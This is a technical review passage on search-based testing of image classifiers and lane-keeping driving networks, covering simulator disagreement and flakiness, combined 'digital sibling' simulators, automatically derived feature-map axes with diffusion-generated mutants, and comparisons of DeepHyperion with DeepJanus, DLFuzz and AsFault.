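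### The same road with different results

A valid road can still give different results in different simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) shows the same network driving a 70-meter road with three bends in three simulators. The car stays in its lane in Udacity but leaves it in BeamNG and Donkey.

Commercial simulators have the same problem. Borg and colleagues tested a pedestrian detection system in two of them, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, and got inconsistent safety violations from the same scenarios, according to Sorokin and colleagues. Even a single simulator can give different results when the same test is repeated, which programmers call flakiness. Amini and colleagues found this to be common in driving simulators. One possible cause is that the simulator and the driving network don't stay exactly in step,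 so a steering command takes effect slightly earlier or later in some runs than in others.

A map of worst inputs is especially sensitive to flakiness, because a single failure is enough to mark a cell. Suppose a search tries ten roads in a cell, and on each the car has a 10% chance of leaving its lane through bad timing alone. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If any road fails, the map keeps a failing road and discards the rest.

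Rerunning the failing road exposes most chance failures. If the tester reruns it five times and accepts it only if the car fails every time, a road with a 10% failure chance will almost never be accepted. But the rule also removes real problems, because a car that fails on a road 90% of the time has only a 59% chance of failing five times in a row.

To measure how much repeated drives vary, Sorokin and colleagues had each of their networks drive 16 moderate roads ten times in each simulator. No drive failed, but the car's greatest distance from the lane center varied by up to about 0.7 meters. On a road where the car usually comes within half a meter of the limit, that much variation could change whether a drive counts as a failure.

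### Two simulators in place of a digital twin

Rerunning a test can't reveal a simulator flaw that recurs on every run. Large car companies address this by building a digital twin, a software copy of a specific vehicle that closely reproduces its physics, but building one can take up to five years. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) proposed a cheaper substitute in *Two is Better Than One*. They call it "digital siblings", two general-purpose simulators whose results a tester combines.

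Biagiola and colleagues chose the simulators BeamNG and Udacity because they work differently. BeamNG models a car as many small masses joined by springs, so the body can bend, while Udacity treats the car as a set of rigid parts. Both simulators can build a two-lane road from the same list of control points, and the researchers matched the colors of the asphalt, grass and lane markings.

The study tested three lane-keeping networks. Its version of DAVE-2 had 2.8 million parameters, while Chauffeur and Epoch, both from a public competition, had 100,000 and 26 million. Biagiola and colleagues trained two versions of each network, one on plain simulator images and the other on simulator images that an image-translation network had made to look like photographs from the camera of a small real car. The training data came from autopilot drives in all three of the study's simulators, including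 the digital twin later used as the standard of comparison.

The procedure had four steps:

1. Run DeepHyperion five times per network in each of the two simulators, with turn count and maximum curvature as the axes.
2. Take the roads found in BeamNG and drive them in Udacity, and the reverse.
3. Combine old and new drives into one map per simulator. Both maps now contain the same roads.
4. Merge the two maps into one by multiplying the failure shares in each cell.

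The comparison was possible because the axes, turn count and curvature, depend only on the road, so a road belongs in the same cell whichever simulator runs it.

### Merging two cells

Suppose the BeamNG search put four roads into one cell and the Udacity search put six there. After the exchange, the network has driven all ten roads in both simulators. If it failed on eight in BeamNG and five in Udacity, the failure shares are 0.8 and 0.5, and the merged value is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. In a second cell, also with ten roads, the network failed on none in BeamNG and nine in Udacity. The merged value is 0 × 0.9 = 0, so the merged map shows no failures there.

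Two cells from the published map for DAVE-2 follow this pattern. On roads with one turn and a maximum curvature of 0.23, the car failed every time in both simulators, so the merged value was 1, and it failed on half of those roads in the digital twin. On roads with three turns and a maximum curvature of 0.25, it failed in Udacity but never in BeamNG, so the merged value was 0. It never failed on those roads in the digital twin either, so multiplying the two simulators' values had removed a false alarm.

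Multiplication combines the failure rates of cells, not the results for individual roads. If a cell contains ten roads and the car fails on the same five in both simulators, the merged value is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The value is also 0.25 if the car fails on five roads in BeamNG and the other five in Udacity, even though it fails on no road in both. A tester who wants the roads where the car fails in both simulators has to go back to the list of drives.

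A road can also be an unfair test even if the system fails on it in both simulators, because a bend that is impossible to drive would cause failures in every realistic simulator. If curvature is per meter, 0.23 corresponds to a bend with a radius of 4.3 meters, about as tight as an ordinary car can turn.

### How well the pair predicted failures

To check the merged maps, Biagiola and colleagues drove all the roads again in the Donkey simulator, a digital twin of a real 1:16-scale electric car. They calculated two numbers for each network, one of which was the cell-by-cell Pearson correlation between the failure shares in a map and those in the twin.

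The other was a prediction score, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of cells flagged as failing that contain a failure in the twin, and recall is the share of the twin's failing cells that get flagged. A perfect predictor scores 1, and guessing would score roughly 0.1 to 0.2 here because only a small share of the cells had failures in the twin.

| Network and training images | Correlation: BeamNG | Correlation: Udacity | Correlation: pair | Prediction: BeamNG | Prediction: Udacity | Prediction: pair |
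|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, plain | 0.650 | 0.583 | **0.710** | 0.654 | 0.512 | **0.684** |
| Chauffeur, plain | **0.733** | 0.588 | 0.700 | **0.774** | 0.715 | 0.742 |
| Epoch, plain | 0.561 | 0.428 | **0.571** | 0.599 | 0.604 | **0.622** |
| DAVE-2, photo-like | 0.391 | 0.377 | **0.457** | **0.403** | 0.306 | 0.398 |
| Chauffeur, photo-like | 0.417 | 0.337 | **0.422** | 0.481 | 0.300 | **0.496** |
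| Epoch, photo-like | 0.469 | **0.521** | 0.450 | 0.586 | 0.565 | **0.641** |

The pair had the highest correlation for four of the six networks and the highest prediction score for a different set of four. Its advantage over BeamNG alone was small, but its advantage over Udacity alone was larger. Averaged over the six networks, the correlation was 0.55 for the pair, 0.54 for BeamNG and 0.47 for Udacity, and the prediction scores were 0.60, 0.58 and 0.50 respectively. Testers without a digital twin don't know which simulator is better, so the main benefit of using both is that it protects them from relying on the worse one.

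Biagiola and colleagues also tried to predict failures in the twin from how far the car strayed from the lane center in each simulator, whether or not it failed. They combined the two simulators by keeping the smaller value in each cell. With this measure, BeamNG alone had a higher correlation than the pair for all six networks. The pair's prediction score was higher than BeamNG's for three networks and equal for the other three.

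The best correlation in the table, 0.733, accounts for only 54% of the variation between cells in the twin. The correlations are weaker for the photo-like networks, perhaps because there were fewer failures to predict. Those networks finished 92% to 96% of 25 random roads in the twin, compared with 52% to 84% for the plain versions.

### What the pair misses

If the car fails on a kind of road in Udacity and in the real world but never in BeamNG, multiplying the two simulators' maps sets that cell to zero. For the plain version of Chauffeur, adding Udacity lowered both the correlation and the prediction score compared with BeamNG alone. Neither number measures how many real failures the merging removed.

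Biagiola and colleagues defend the strict rule by arguing that field testing is expensive and a limited budget is better spent on failures that occur in both simulators. In a safety check, however, a missed failure can do more harm than a wasted test. A tester can use the merged map to decide what to test first and keep the cells that failed in only one simulator as a second list.

The standard used to check the failures is also a simulation. Biagiola and colleagues cite earlier work in which three networks produced steering angles in the Donkey simulator that were statistically indistinguishable from those of the real small car. Similar steering doesn't guarantee the same failures, because two cars can steer alike on most of a road yet differ in whether they leave it at the sharpest bend. Nobody in the study drove a physical car on the failing roads, and results for a car at 1:16 scale may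 not carry over to a full-size one.

### Searching in several simulators at once

With digital siblings, each search uses only one simulator. It may spend hours refining failures that do not exist in the other, and half of the total budget goes to rerunning roads. MultiSim, a tool from a 2025 study by Sorokin and colleagues, avoids this by driving every new road in two simulators immediately. It favors roads on which the car does badly in both and the two results are close, as well as roads that differ from earlier ones.

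The experiments used a vision transformer (a newer type of image network), DAVE-2, and TCP, a network that also receives points along the planned route. Sorokin and colleagues searched for failures with each pair of simulators from BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey, and used the third to check them. They sorted the failures into a feature map by turn count and curvature, picked three failing roads from each failing cell and drove each road five times in the third simulator. A failure counted as confirmed only if the car failed all five times. Failures found by searching in only one simulator had to pass this check in both of the others.

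On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures passed, compared with 65% of those from digital siblings and 47% of those from a single simulator. Part of the gap follows from the design, since a road found by MultiSim has already failed in two simulators and has only one check left. The 47% is still a useful warning for anyone reading a map from a single simulator, because on average more than half of the failures checked did not repeat reliably in both other simulators. For DAVE-2 in BeamNG, the combination closest to DeepHyperion's driving experiments, a somewhat higher share passed, at more than 55%.

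The results behind these averages vary widely between networks. BeamNG and Donkey together reached 99% for DAVE-2 and 98% for the vision transformer, but only about 26% for TCP. The best pair for TCP was BeamNG and Udacity, at 80%. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that the right pair depends on whether a network's failures come mostly from controlling the car or from interpreting the image, which a tester may not know in advance.

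The 99% may also be high because the check was easy to pass. The third simulator in that case was Udacity, where Sorokin and colleagues noticed that the car could not steer as sharply as in the other two. A car with weaker steering will tend to fail on any road that is already difficult, so failures may recur in Udacity for reasons unrelated to the network.

To save time, Sorokin and colleagues trained a random forest to predict from a road's shape whether the test result would differ between two simulators, and skipped roads where a difference seemed likely. Confirmed failures per run rose from 4.1 to 8.3 for TCP, but only from 23.0 to 25.3 for DAVE-2 and from 15.5 to 15.8 for the vision transformer.

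On the feature maps, the roads with predicted disagreements between simulators lay between the failing and passing cells. On these roads the car is close to its limit in any simulator, so a small difference in physics can decide the result. The border of a failing region is therefore less certain than its middle, and a tester with time for only a few reruns in a second simulator should start with the roads along that border.

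## Maps whose features come from a neural network

Counting light pixels works for digits, but photographs of pizza differ in toppings, camera angle, lighting, the table under the plate and how much of the pizza is in the frame. People notice these properties at once, but formulas to measure them are hard to write. The outline method for mutating digits doesn't work on color photographs either.

Zohdinasab and colleagues built DeepTheia, published in 2026, to get around both problems. It fills a map with the same kind of search as DeepHyperion-CS and uses the same fitness function for classifiers. But it takes the map's axes from a neural network and changes photographs with an image generator.

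### From an image to a cell

On the way to its answer, an image classifier computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Those in the later layers respond to combinations of shapes, colors and textures, so similar images tend to have similar activations. DeepTheia places an image on the map in three steps:

1. Run the image through a network and record the activations of a late layer. This list of numbers is the feature vector.
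2. Compress the feature vector to two numbers with principal component analysis.
3. Divide the range of each number into 25 intervals, which gives the image a column and a row.

The network in step 1 can be the classifier under test, in which case DeepTheia reads a layer just before the softmax. It can also be VGG16, a 16-layer image-recognition network from the University of Oxford. The VGG16 layer that DeepTheia reads has 25,088 activations for a 224-by-224-pixel photograph.

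Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the feature vectors vary most. If h is an image's feature vector and μ is the average vector, the two coordinates are

l₁ = w₁ · (h − μ) and l₂ = w₂ · (h − μ)

where w₁ is the direction of length 1 that gives l₁ the largest possible variance, and w₂ is the best direction at right angles to it. Suppose there are only two activations and they rise and fall together by equal amounts. Then w₁ is (0.71, 0.71), and an image whose activations are 3 and 5 above average has l₁ = 0.71 × 3 + 0.71 × 5 ≈ 5.7. DeepTheia fits the analysis to the training images of one class, such as all the pizzas, so the axes describe how pizzas differ from one another.

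The axes have no names, so a developer who reads that failures lie near 5.7 on the first axis doesn't know what to photograph. The method also picks the axes without using test results. If pizza photographs vary most in how close the camera was, but the classifier fails when there is salad on the plate, the failures may be scattered over the map.

Two coordinates also discard a lot of information. *TopoMap* (De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella, 2025) presents another automatic method, which keeps 86 numbers for each digit.

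Using the tested network's own activations has two further drawbacks. Retraining the network can move an image to another cell, as on a behavioral map, which doesn't happen with VGG16. The classifier also computes its answer from those activations, so images close together on the map will tend to get the same answer. Some of the separation between failures and passes therefore results from the choice of features, much as it did with the car's mean lateral position.

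### Changing a photograph with a diffusion model

For digits, DeepTheia still moves points on the outline, so a comparison with DeepHyperion-CS mainly tests the axes. For photographs, it uses Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model, which is a network that creates images by removing noise. During training, a program mixes a clean image x₀ with random noise ε:

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

As the step t rises, a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and the image disappears into the noise. The network ε_θ learns to predict the noise by minimizing ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖². Once trained, it can start from a noisy image and repeatedly remove a little of the predicted noise. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image and uses a text prompt to steer the result.

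DeepTheia gives the model a reference photograph and a prompt such as "A photo of pizza, best quality, extremely detailed". A procedure called RIVAL keeps each mutant close to the reference in content and style, and generating a mutant takes 50 denoising steps. Zohdinasab and colleagues first trained the model for another 3,000 steps on ImageNet's training photographs of the class, plus 200 pictures the model had generated. Such training typically takes several hours on a graphics card, but a tester does it only once for each system.

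### Whether a generated teddy bear is still a teddy bear

The prompt is supposed to keep the label correct. The 2026 paper describes this as a guarantee, but Zohdinasab's thesis, which contains an earlier version of the work, says in one place that the label stays correct "with high probability". Neither reports asking people whether the mutants still showed the right object.

Results from the same image generator suggest that the prompt is not enough to keep an image in its intended class. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) also adapted Stable Diffusion 1.5 to ImageNet's pizza and teddy bear classes and searched for images that a classifier got wrong. Two people then judged each image. Among the misclassified images that both considered valid, 86% to 93% of the pizza images still showed pizzas, depending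 on the size of the mutations, but only 49% to 56% of the teddy bear images still showed teddy bears.

DeepTheia may be better at keeping the pictured object the same. Maryam and colleagues used no reference photograph when they changed the random numbers from which the model starts. They also set the guidance scale, which controls how closely the image follows the prompt, to 1.4 during mutation, while DeepTheia uses 5. Still, if even a quarter of DeepTheia's failing teddy bear images no longer showed teddy bears, the map would be a poor guide to the classifier's weaknesses.

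Repeated mutation adds to the risk, because a mutant kept on the map can become the reference for the next one. DeepHyperion-CS limits how far a digit may move from its original seed, but the DeepTheia paper describes no such limit for photographs. In *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) avoid accumulating changes by taking a single step from each original image toward an example of another class. They also treat a changed prediction as a sign of instability, not necessarily an error.

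### Measuring how mixed the cells are

A useful map puts failures in some cells and passes in others. Zohdinasab and colleagues measure this with average cell impurity. For a cell in which a share p of the inputs fail, the impurity is

1 − (p² + (1 − p)²)

If a cell has eight failures and two passes, its impurity is 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.32. Impurity is 0 if all the inputs fail or all pass, and peaks at 0.5 when half fail. A map's score is the unweighted average impurity of its filled cells, so a cell with two images counts as much as one with 200.

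Average cell impurity can be low for reasons unrelated to the axes. If only 1% of the inputs fail, assigning inputs to cells at random would still give an average impurity of at most about 0.02. Cells with a single input also lower the average, because their impurity is always 0. About 40% of the cells on the photograph maps are of this kind, so if the average over all cells is 0.021, the average over cells with at least two images is about 0.035.

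Impurity is also biased low in cells with two images. If half of all inputs fail and two land in a cell at random, the cell's expected impurity is 0.25, not 0.5. A finer grid has more of these nearly empty cells, so it lowers the measured impurity even if the axes are no better. Zohdinasab and colleagues found similar shares of single-input cells with both sources of features, so the comparison between the sources is more reliable than the absolute values.

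### Digits: automatic axes against hand-made ones

The digit experiments used handwritten fives, with ten one-hour runs for each tool and set of axes. Zohdinasab and colleagues trained a normal classifier and a weak one, whose learning rate was a thousand times lower. The weak classifier reached a test accuracy of only 88.12%. The table shows the maps for the unaltered MNIST test images and for the images the searches generated.

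| Axes | Filled cells: test images | Impurity: test images | Filled cells: generated | Impurity: generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuity, boldness | 93 | 0.006 | 269.2 | 0.070 |
| Rotation, boldness | 217 | 0.007 | 288.6 | 0.031 |
| Rotation, discontinuity | 88 | 0.005 | 279.2 | 0.083 |
| Normal classifier's activations | 225 | 0.004 | 262.5 | 0.028 |
| Weak classifier's activations | 278 | 0.196 | 357.1 | 0.169 |
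| VGG16's activations | 272 | 0.008 | 346.3 | 0.052 |

The generated images test the axes better, because the test images include too few failures for failures and non-failures to mix much. On the generated images, the normal classifier's activations gave the lowest impurity, 0.028. The paper reports this as a significant improvement over the hand-made features, but rotation and boldness came very close at 0.031, without the advantage of being taken from the classifier itself.

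VGG16 has no such advantage, and its results are more mixed. Its map had lower impurity than two of the hand-made maps and covered more cells than any of them. The paper reports no significant difference in impurity between the VGG16 map and the hand-made map of rotation and boldness. That is hard to reconcile with the printed values, which over ten runs each are 0.052 ± 0.007 for VGG16 and 0.031 ± 0.005 for rotation and boldness.

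For digits, automatic features did about as well as the best hand-made pair and clearly better than the other two pairs. A tester picking features by hand could easily have chosen one of the worse pairs. The best pair includes rotation, the metric that matched people's ratings least well, so agreement with human ratings was a poor guide to which axes would separate the failures.

### Why the weak network filled the most cells

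The weak classifier's activations produced the fullest map, with 357 filled cells, and by far the most mixed one. Zohdinasab and colleagues explain that a poorly trained network hasn't learned which differences between digits matter. It may give two nearly identical fives different activations, which puts them in separate cells and raises the count. Most of the filled cells were dark, and the map had no clear failing region.

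Filling many cells therefore does not necessarily make a map good, though the VGG16 map had almost as many filled cells and less than a third of the impurity.

Besides the axes, the comparison also changes which network's failures are mapped. The normal classifier gets 89 of the 10,000 MNIST test images wrong. Even if all 89 were fives and each shared a cell with exactly one correctly classified image, the average impurity over 278 cells would be 89 × 0.5 / 278 = 0.16. The table gives 0.196 for the weak network's map of the test images, so that map must show the weak network's own mistakes. More failures can raise impurity whatever the axes, because there are more of them to mix with correctly classified images. To isolate the effect of poor features, a tester could map the normal classifier's failures using the weak network's activations.

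### Photographs of pizza and teddy bears

For photographs, the system under test was ResNet50, a widely used network that correctly classifies 81.17% of ImageNet's test photographs. Each search started from 100 training photographs of pizza or teddy bears and ran for three hours. These classes had no hand-made features, so the only comparison is between the two networks that supplied the axes.

| Class and source of axes | Filled cells: training photographs | Impurity: training photographs | Filled cells: generated | Impurity: generated |
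|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza, ResNet50 | 276 | 0.048 | 146.4 | 0.021 |
| Pizza, VGG16 | 272 | 0.039 | 185.4 | 0.011 |
| Teddy bear, ResNet50 | 229 | 0.100 | 163.9 | 0.061 |
| Teddy bear, VGG16 | 251 | 0.052 | 159.2 | 0.047 |

VGG16 gave the lower impurity for both classes, although ResNet50 made the mistakes. This is useful because a developer can build a map before the system under test is good enough to supply its own features.

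For these two classes, three hours of generating new images filled fewer cells than ImageNet's own training photographs did, the reverse of the digit results. ImageNet has about 1,300 training photographs per class, while each search started from 100 and used a slow image generator.

According to the paper's summary, the maps have an impurity below 0.04 and more than 200 filled cells. Among the maps of generated images with automatic features, only the digit map based on the normal classifier's activations meets both conditions. The hand-made map of rotation and boldness also meets them.

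### Clusters in place of a grid

TopoMap also doesn't use hand-made features, but it clusters existing inputs instead of generating new ones. It tries several combinations of methods for compressing and clustering the data. For each combination, it trains a network to predict an input's cluster from the raw input, then measures the network's accuracy on the two clusters that are hardest to tell apart. It keeps the combination with the highest accuracy on that pair. For MNIST, this produced 90 clusters across the ten digits.

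De Vita and colleagues compared these clusters with DeepHyperion's hand-made features on six digit classifiers. TopoMap separated misclassified images from the rest more cleanly for three, and DeepHyperion for the other three. For one small network, the impurity was 0.131 with TopoMap and 0.192 with DeepHyperion, but for a larger one it was 0.102 and 0.066. DeepTheia's automatic features likewise matched good hand-made ones without consistently beating them.

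De Vita and colleagues also tried TopoMap on 2,432 driving images with recorded steering angles, which it sorted into nine clusters. They trained deliberately faulty copies of several networks and, for each fault, selected clusters, starting with those richest in errors, until the fault was statistically detectable. For the steering network, this took 30% of the images on average, and a random selection of the same size would have revealed the fault 88% of the time. For digits, it took 2.5% of the images, and a random selection would have revealed the fault only 42% of the time.

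The clusters were much less helpful for steering. Both comparisons also favor TopoMap, because De Vita and colleagues picked the clusters after seeing where the errors were. Each input in the steering data is a single camera image, so such a map can't show the roads where a car leaves its lane.

### What people recognize in a cell

Because the automatic axes have no names, Zohdinasab and colleagues tested whether people could at least see that the images in a cell belonged together. They drew ten cells at random from a digit map and ten from a photograph map. For each question, participants saw four images from one cell beside four images from cells at least nine steps apart, and said which group's images were more alike or that there was no difference.

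They collected 40 responses for each dataset. With ten questions in each, that makes 400 judgments per dataset. In both cases, people chose the images from the single cell 78.25% of the time. They chose the random group in 4% of the digit questions and 8.75% of the photograph questions, and saw no difference in the rest. (The printed digit percentages add up to 100.75%, so at least one of them is slightly off.)

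This shows that the cells aren't arbitrary, but the task was easy. The random images came from distant parts of the map, so people didn't have to tell a cell from its neighbors. They also didn't have to say what the images had in common or predict which new images would fail. Four pizza images may look alike because they are all close-ups, while the classifier fails on them because of the olives. The thesis called the measured quality "understandability", but the 2026 paper's term, "cohesiveness", is more accurate.

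In a harder task, De Vita and colleagues showed people 15 examples from each of two TopoMap clusters and asked them to sort new images between the two. For digits, people tended to be more accurate on the pairs of clusters where the network was also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.735. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, the correlation was only 0.351 and not statistically significant.

When asked how they had sorted the digits, 65% of participants mentioned boldness and 58% mentioned orientation. DeepHyperion already uses both as axes. For photographs, which lack hand-made features, people and the network seem to have relied on different properties, although the images' low resolution may also have made the task harder.

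Finding a cause requires changing one property and leaving the rest alone. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, do this with StyleGAN, an image generator that has thousands of numerical controls, many of which affect a single visible property. Their tool, Detect, shifts one control at a time and checks whether the classifier's raw score for the correct class changes by more than a threshold:

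|F(x′) − F(x)| > τ

Here x is the original image, x′ is the changed one, F is the score and τ is the threshold. A vision-language model then names the property that changed and judges whether it should matter. For example, if a classifier detects glasses, removing them should change its answer, but altering the person's eyebrows should not. In some of the published examples, a change that should not have mattered did cause a wrong answer.

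Unlike a DeepTheia cell, Detect gives a named property and some evidence that it affects the result. This evidence is limited because the controls aren't fully independent, so an edit to the glasses, for example, can also slightly alter the eyebrows. Detect also doesn't try to cover every combination of properties. A tester could use a map to find groups of failures, then investigate them by changing one property at a time.

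### Retraining on the mapped failures

Zohdinasab and colleagues also used the failures DeepTheia found to retrain the classifiers. They split the failing images from each run in half, trained on one half together with other images, and tested on the other half. Accuracy on the failing images was 0% before retraining, because each was an image the classifier had misclassified.

| System and source of axes | Held-out failures: after | Original test images: before | Original test images: after |
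|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, normal classifier | 99.59% | 99.25% | 99.27% |
| Digits, VGG16 | 99.96% | 99.25% | 99.27% |
| Pizza, ResNet50 | 51.16% ± 16.80 | 79.17% | 76.73% |
| Pizza, VGG16 | 63.33% ± 28.18 | 79.22% | 76.58% |

The digit classifier learned to classify almost all of the held-out failures correctly without getting worse on ordinary digits. However, many of the images in the two halves were probably made from the same handwritten fives, so the test is easier than one on new handwriting. Every failure also had the label "5", so a network could score well by labeling any oddly shaped digit "5". Testing on distorted sixes and nines would show whether the classifier does this.

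An accuracy of 99.96% may be too high. If about 7% of the failing digits no longer look like fives, as with DeepJanus, the retrained network has learned to classify some of those images as fives.

The pizza results are weaker. Accuracy on the held-out failures varied widely between runs, and accuracy on the original photographs fell by about 2.5 percentage points. The paper calls this no significant drop, but the reported variation in the new accuracy is only 0.02 to 0.03 points. If a run supplied ten pizzas for training, the procedure added ten photographs from each of the other 999 classes, which left about 40,000 for testing. A 2.5-point drop on those is about 1,000 more mistakes, far more than the handful of unusual pizza images that the training corrected.

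The loss probably comes from the retraining procedure rather than DeepTheia's images, because a simpler way of generating images had the same effect. As a baseline, Zohdinasab and colleagues generated ten images with the ordinary Stable Diffusion model and the prompt "A photo of pizza", then retrained ResNet50 in the same way. Its accuracy on the original photographs fell from 79.19% to 76.68%.

The baseline's other result conflicts with the paper's explanation of it. The paper reports accuracy on the plain generated pictures of 0.58% ± 0.16 before retraining and 0.66% ± 0.21 after, and says the gain is small because the pictures show typical pizzas that are easy to classify. If they were easy, accuracy before retraining should have been high, but the reported figure is close to zero.

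The values may be fractions with a percent sign added by mistake, which would make them 58% and 66%. An average of 0.58% with so little variation is implausible because, with at most ten test pictures, each correct answer adds at least ten percentage points. Even at 58% and 66%, ResNet50 would have gotten about four in ten of the supposedly easy pictures wrong.

Each method was tested only on its own kind of picture. DeepTheia's test set contained only failures, which left much more room for improvement. To learn whether searching for failures is worth the extra effort, a tester would have to retrain one copy of ResNet50 on plain generated pizza pictures and another on DeepTheia's, then test both on the same held-out failures.

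## Comparing the map with worst-case search and random testing

A tester with ten hours of simulator time could fill a feature map, search for the worst roads without one, or test the car on random roads. These methods may differ in how many failures they find, how many kinds they find, and how well they show where failures occur. Doing well on one measure doesn't guarantee doing well on the others. For example, a search can find 200 lane departures on nearly the same hairpin, and even a varied list of 20 failures doesn't show which roads the car can handle.

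### The rival tools

In their two papers on DeepHyperion, Zohdinasab and colleagues compare it with three other test generators: DeepJanus, DLFuzz and AsFault.

Riccio and Tonella's DeepJanus searches for the border between correct behavior and failure and returns pairs of similar inputs, one from each side. It uses NSGA-II, a multi-objective genetic algorithm. NSGA-II gives priority to candidates that no other candidate beats on every objective, so it can keep a road that is less dangerous than another but more unusual. DeepJanus rewards unusual inputs, measured by their distance from its other solutions rather than by features such as turn count. DeepJanus and DeepHyperion change digits and roads through the same input models, so differences in their results come mostly from how they search.

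DLFuzz changes the pixels of existing images and uses neuron coverage to guide the changes. Zohdinasab and colleagues ran it only on digits, because it can alter single camera images but not the road. Its results on the two rotation maps are less reliable than those on the map of discontinuity and boldness, because faint background noise can change an image's measured tilt even if the digit looks the same.

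AsFault, which generates roads with a single-objective genetic algorithm, appears only in the second paper, and only in the driving experiments.

### The first comparison

In the 2021 paper, Zohdinasab and colleagues gave every tool the same budget of 30 one-hour runs on digits and 10 ten-hour runs on driving. The table shows the average number of misbehaviors per run, counting similar ones separately.

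| System | Tool and map axes | Misbehaviors per run |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | DeepHyperion: rotation, boldness | 7,292 |
| Digits | DeepHyperion: discontinuity, boldness | 2,658 |
| Digits | DeepHyperion: rotation, discontinuity | 1,163 |
| Digits | DLFuzz | 111 |
| Digits | DeepJanus | 43 |
| Driving | DeepHyperion: mean lateral position, turn count | 213 |
| Driving | DeepHyperion: mean lateral position, steering variation | 183 |
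| Driving | DeepHyperion: mean lateral position, minimum radius | 161 |
| Driving | DeepHyperion: turn count, minimum radius | 143 |
| Driving | DeepHyperion: turn count, steering variation | 140 |
| Driving | DeepJanus | 5.2 |

DeepHyperion also mapped more misbehaviors than the other tools. It found more than 100 on each digit map, and on the map of rotation and boldness it found over 250 more than the next-best tool. On the driving maps, it averaged between 10.5 and 53.4 misbehaviors. The highest average was on the map of mean lateral position and steering variation, where DeepJanus found about 5. DeepHyperion also filled at least 47 more cells than DeepJanus on every driving map.

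DeepHyperion's lead over DeepJanus is much smaller when similar failures count only once. On the map of mean lateral position and steering variation, DeepHyperion found 35 times as many failures, but they fell into only about ten times as many cells. Its 183 failing drives fell into 53 cells, while nearly every DeepJanus failure was the only one in its cell.

The totals in the table are also counted differently. A map with at most 625 cells can't hold 7,292 failures, so DeepHyperion's total must include inputs its search generated and discarded. DeepJanus's total appears to cover only its final output, which contains one failure per pair, and to exclude any others it found during the hour.

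### Counting what the rivals discarded

The second paper corrects this by reporting two results for each tool. The "black box" result covers only the inputs the tool returns to its user, and the "white box" result covers everything it generated during the run. The two are the same for DeepHyperion and AsFault. DLFuzz returns all the failures it finds, so only its count of filled cells changes. Counting all generated inputs improves DeepJanus's results more than any other tool's.

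On digits, both versions of DeepHyperion, the illumination tool, still found significantly more mapped misbehaviors than DeepJanus and DLFuzz, and they took the lead within three minutes of the one-hour run. DeepHyperion-CS found more than 200 on each map. The advantage in coverage shrank, however. The first paper reported up to eight times as many filled cells as the other tools. In the recount, DeepHyperion-CS filled about three times as many as DeepJanus on its best map, even though it was a better tool than the original DeepHyperion.

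The driving results changed more:

| Driving map | Mapped misbehaviors: DeepHyperion-CS against DeepJanus, all inputs | Filled cells |
|---|---|---|
| Mean lateral position, steering variation | no significant difference | DeepHyperion-CS more |
| Mean lateral position, turn count | DeepHyperion-CS more | DeepHyperion-CS more |
| Steering variation, maximum curvature | no significant difference | DeepHyperion-CS more |

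On two of the three maps, DeepJanus reached a similar number of failing cells about as quickly, even though its search never used the axes. The tenfold advantage reported in the first paper did not recur. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the tools were equal, because there were only 10 to 20 runs per map and the stopping rule didn't take DeepJanus into account.

For a developer who only wants a varied list of driving failures, DeepJanus may therefore do nearly as well, if someone saves the inputs it normally discards. Many of the additional cells that DeepHyperion-CS filled contain only roads that the car handled, which helps a developer see where a failing region ends.

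AsFault found almost no failures in any run, but the experiment differed from the setting it was designed for. AsFault generates longer roads than the other tools, so Zohdinasab and colleagues cut each road into segments before placing them on the map. They also replaced AsFault's method of detecting failures with the one the other tools used. One road could then fill several cells, which helped AsFault, but the longer drives left time for fewer roads. Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that AsFault may be better suited to higher speeds and longer roads. If the car needs a long straight to pick up speed before it fails on a bend, a low-speed test would miss the kind of failure AsFault is good at finding. AsFault's result is therefore weak evidence against single-objective search in general.

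### Why sparseness can't rank the tools

Both papers also report sparseness, the average distance from each failing cell to the failing cell farthest from it. With M as the set of failing cells and d(i, j) as the distance in columns plus rows, the formula is

sparseness = (1/|M|) · Σᵢ maxⱼ d(i, j)

A tool that finds only two failures, in opposite corners of a 25-by-25 map, gets the highest possible score of 48, because the failures are 24 columns and 24 rows apart. Another tool that finds a failure in all 625 cells gets a lower score, about 36.5, because the score averages the distance from each failure to the one farthest from it, and that distance falls from 48 at the corners to 24 at the center.

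Finding a new failure can even lower the score. If the first tool finds a third failure in the center of the map, the three distances are 48, 48 and 24, and the average drops from 48 to 40.

The second paper also measures the average distance between all pairs of failing cells. This gives 48 for the two corners and about 16.7 for the full map, so it has the same problem. Its one advantage is that a short list of failing cells doesn't get a high score just for being short. If a tool's failing cells were a random selection from the map, the expected score would be about 16.7 however many there were.

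DeepJanus's final output scored significantly higher than DeepHyperion-CS's on both versions of the sparseness measure for two of the three driving maps. Zohdinasab and colleagues attribute this to DeepJanus finding only a few failures, far apart along the border between passing and failing. The failures probably were widely spread, since DeepJanus rewards distance, but the measure doesn't account for how few there were. AsFault also scored higher than DeepHyperion-CS on the sparseness of filled cells because it filled so few.

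To measure spread, a tester could merge the 625 cells into a five-by-five grid and count how many of the 25 large cells contain a failure. Two failures in opposite corners would score 2, a failure in every large cell would score 25, and an additional failure could never lower the score.

### Whether counting cells is fair

Counting failing cells favors DeepHyperion because it searches by cell. It receives the axes before the run begins, keeps an input for every cell it reaches, and uses those inputs as parents for new ones. DeepJanus and DLFuzz do not use the axes, and the researchers sort their results into cells afterward. A tool designed to fill a grid is likely to fill more of it than tools designed for other purposes.

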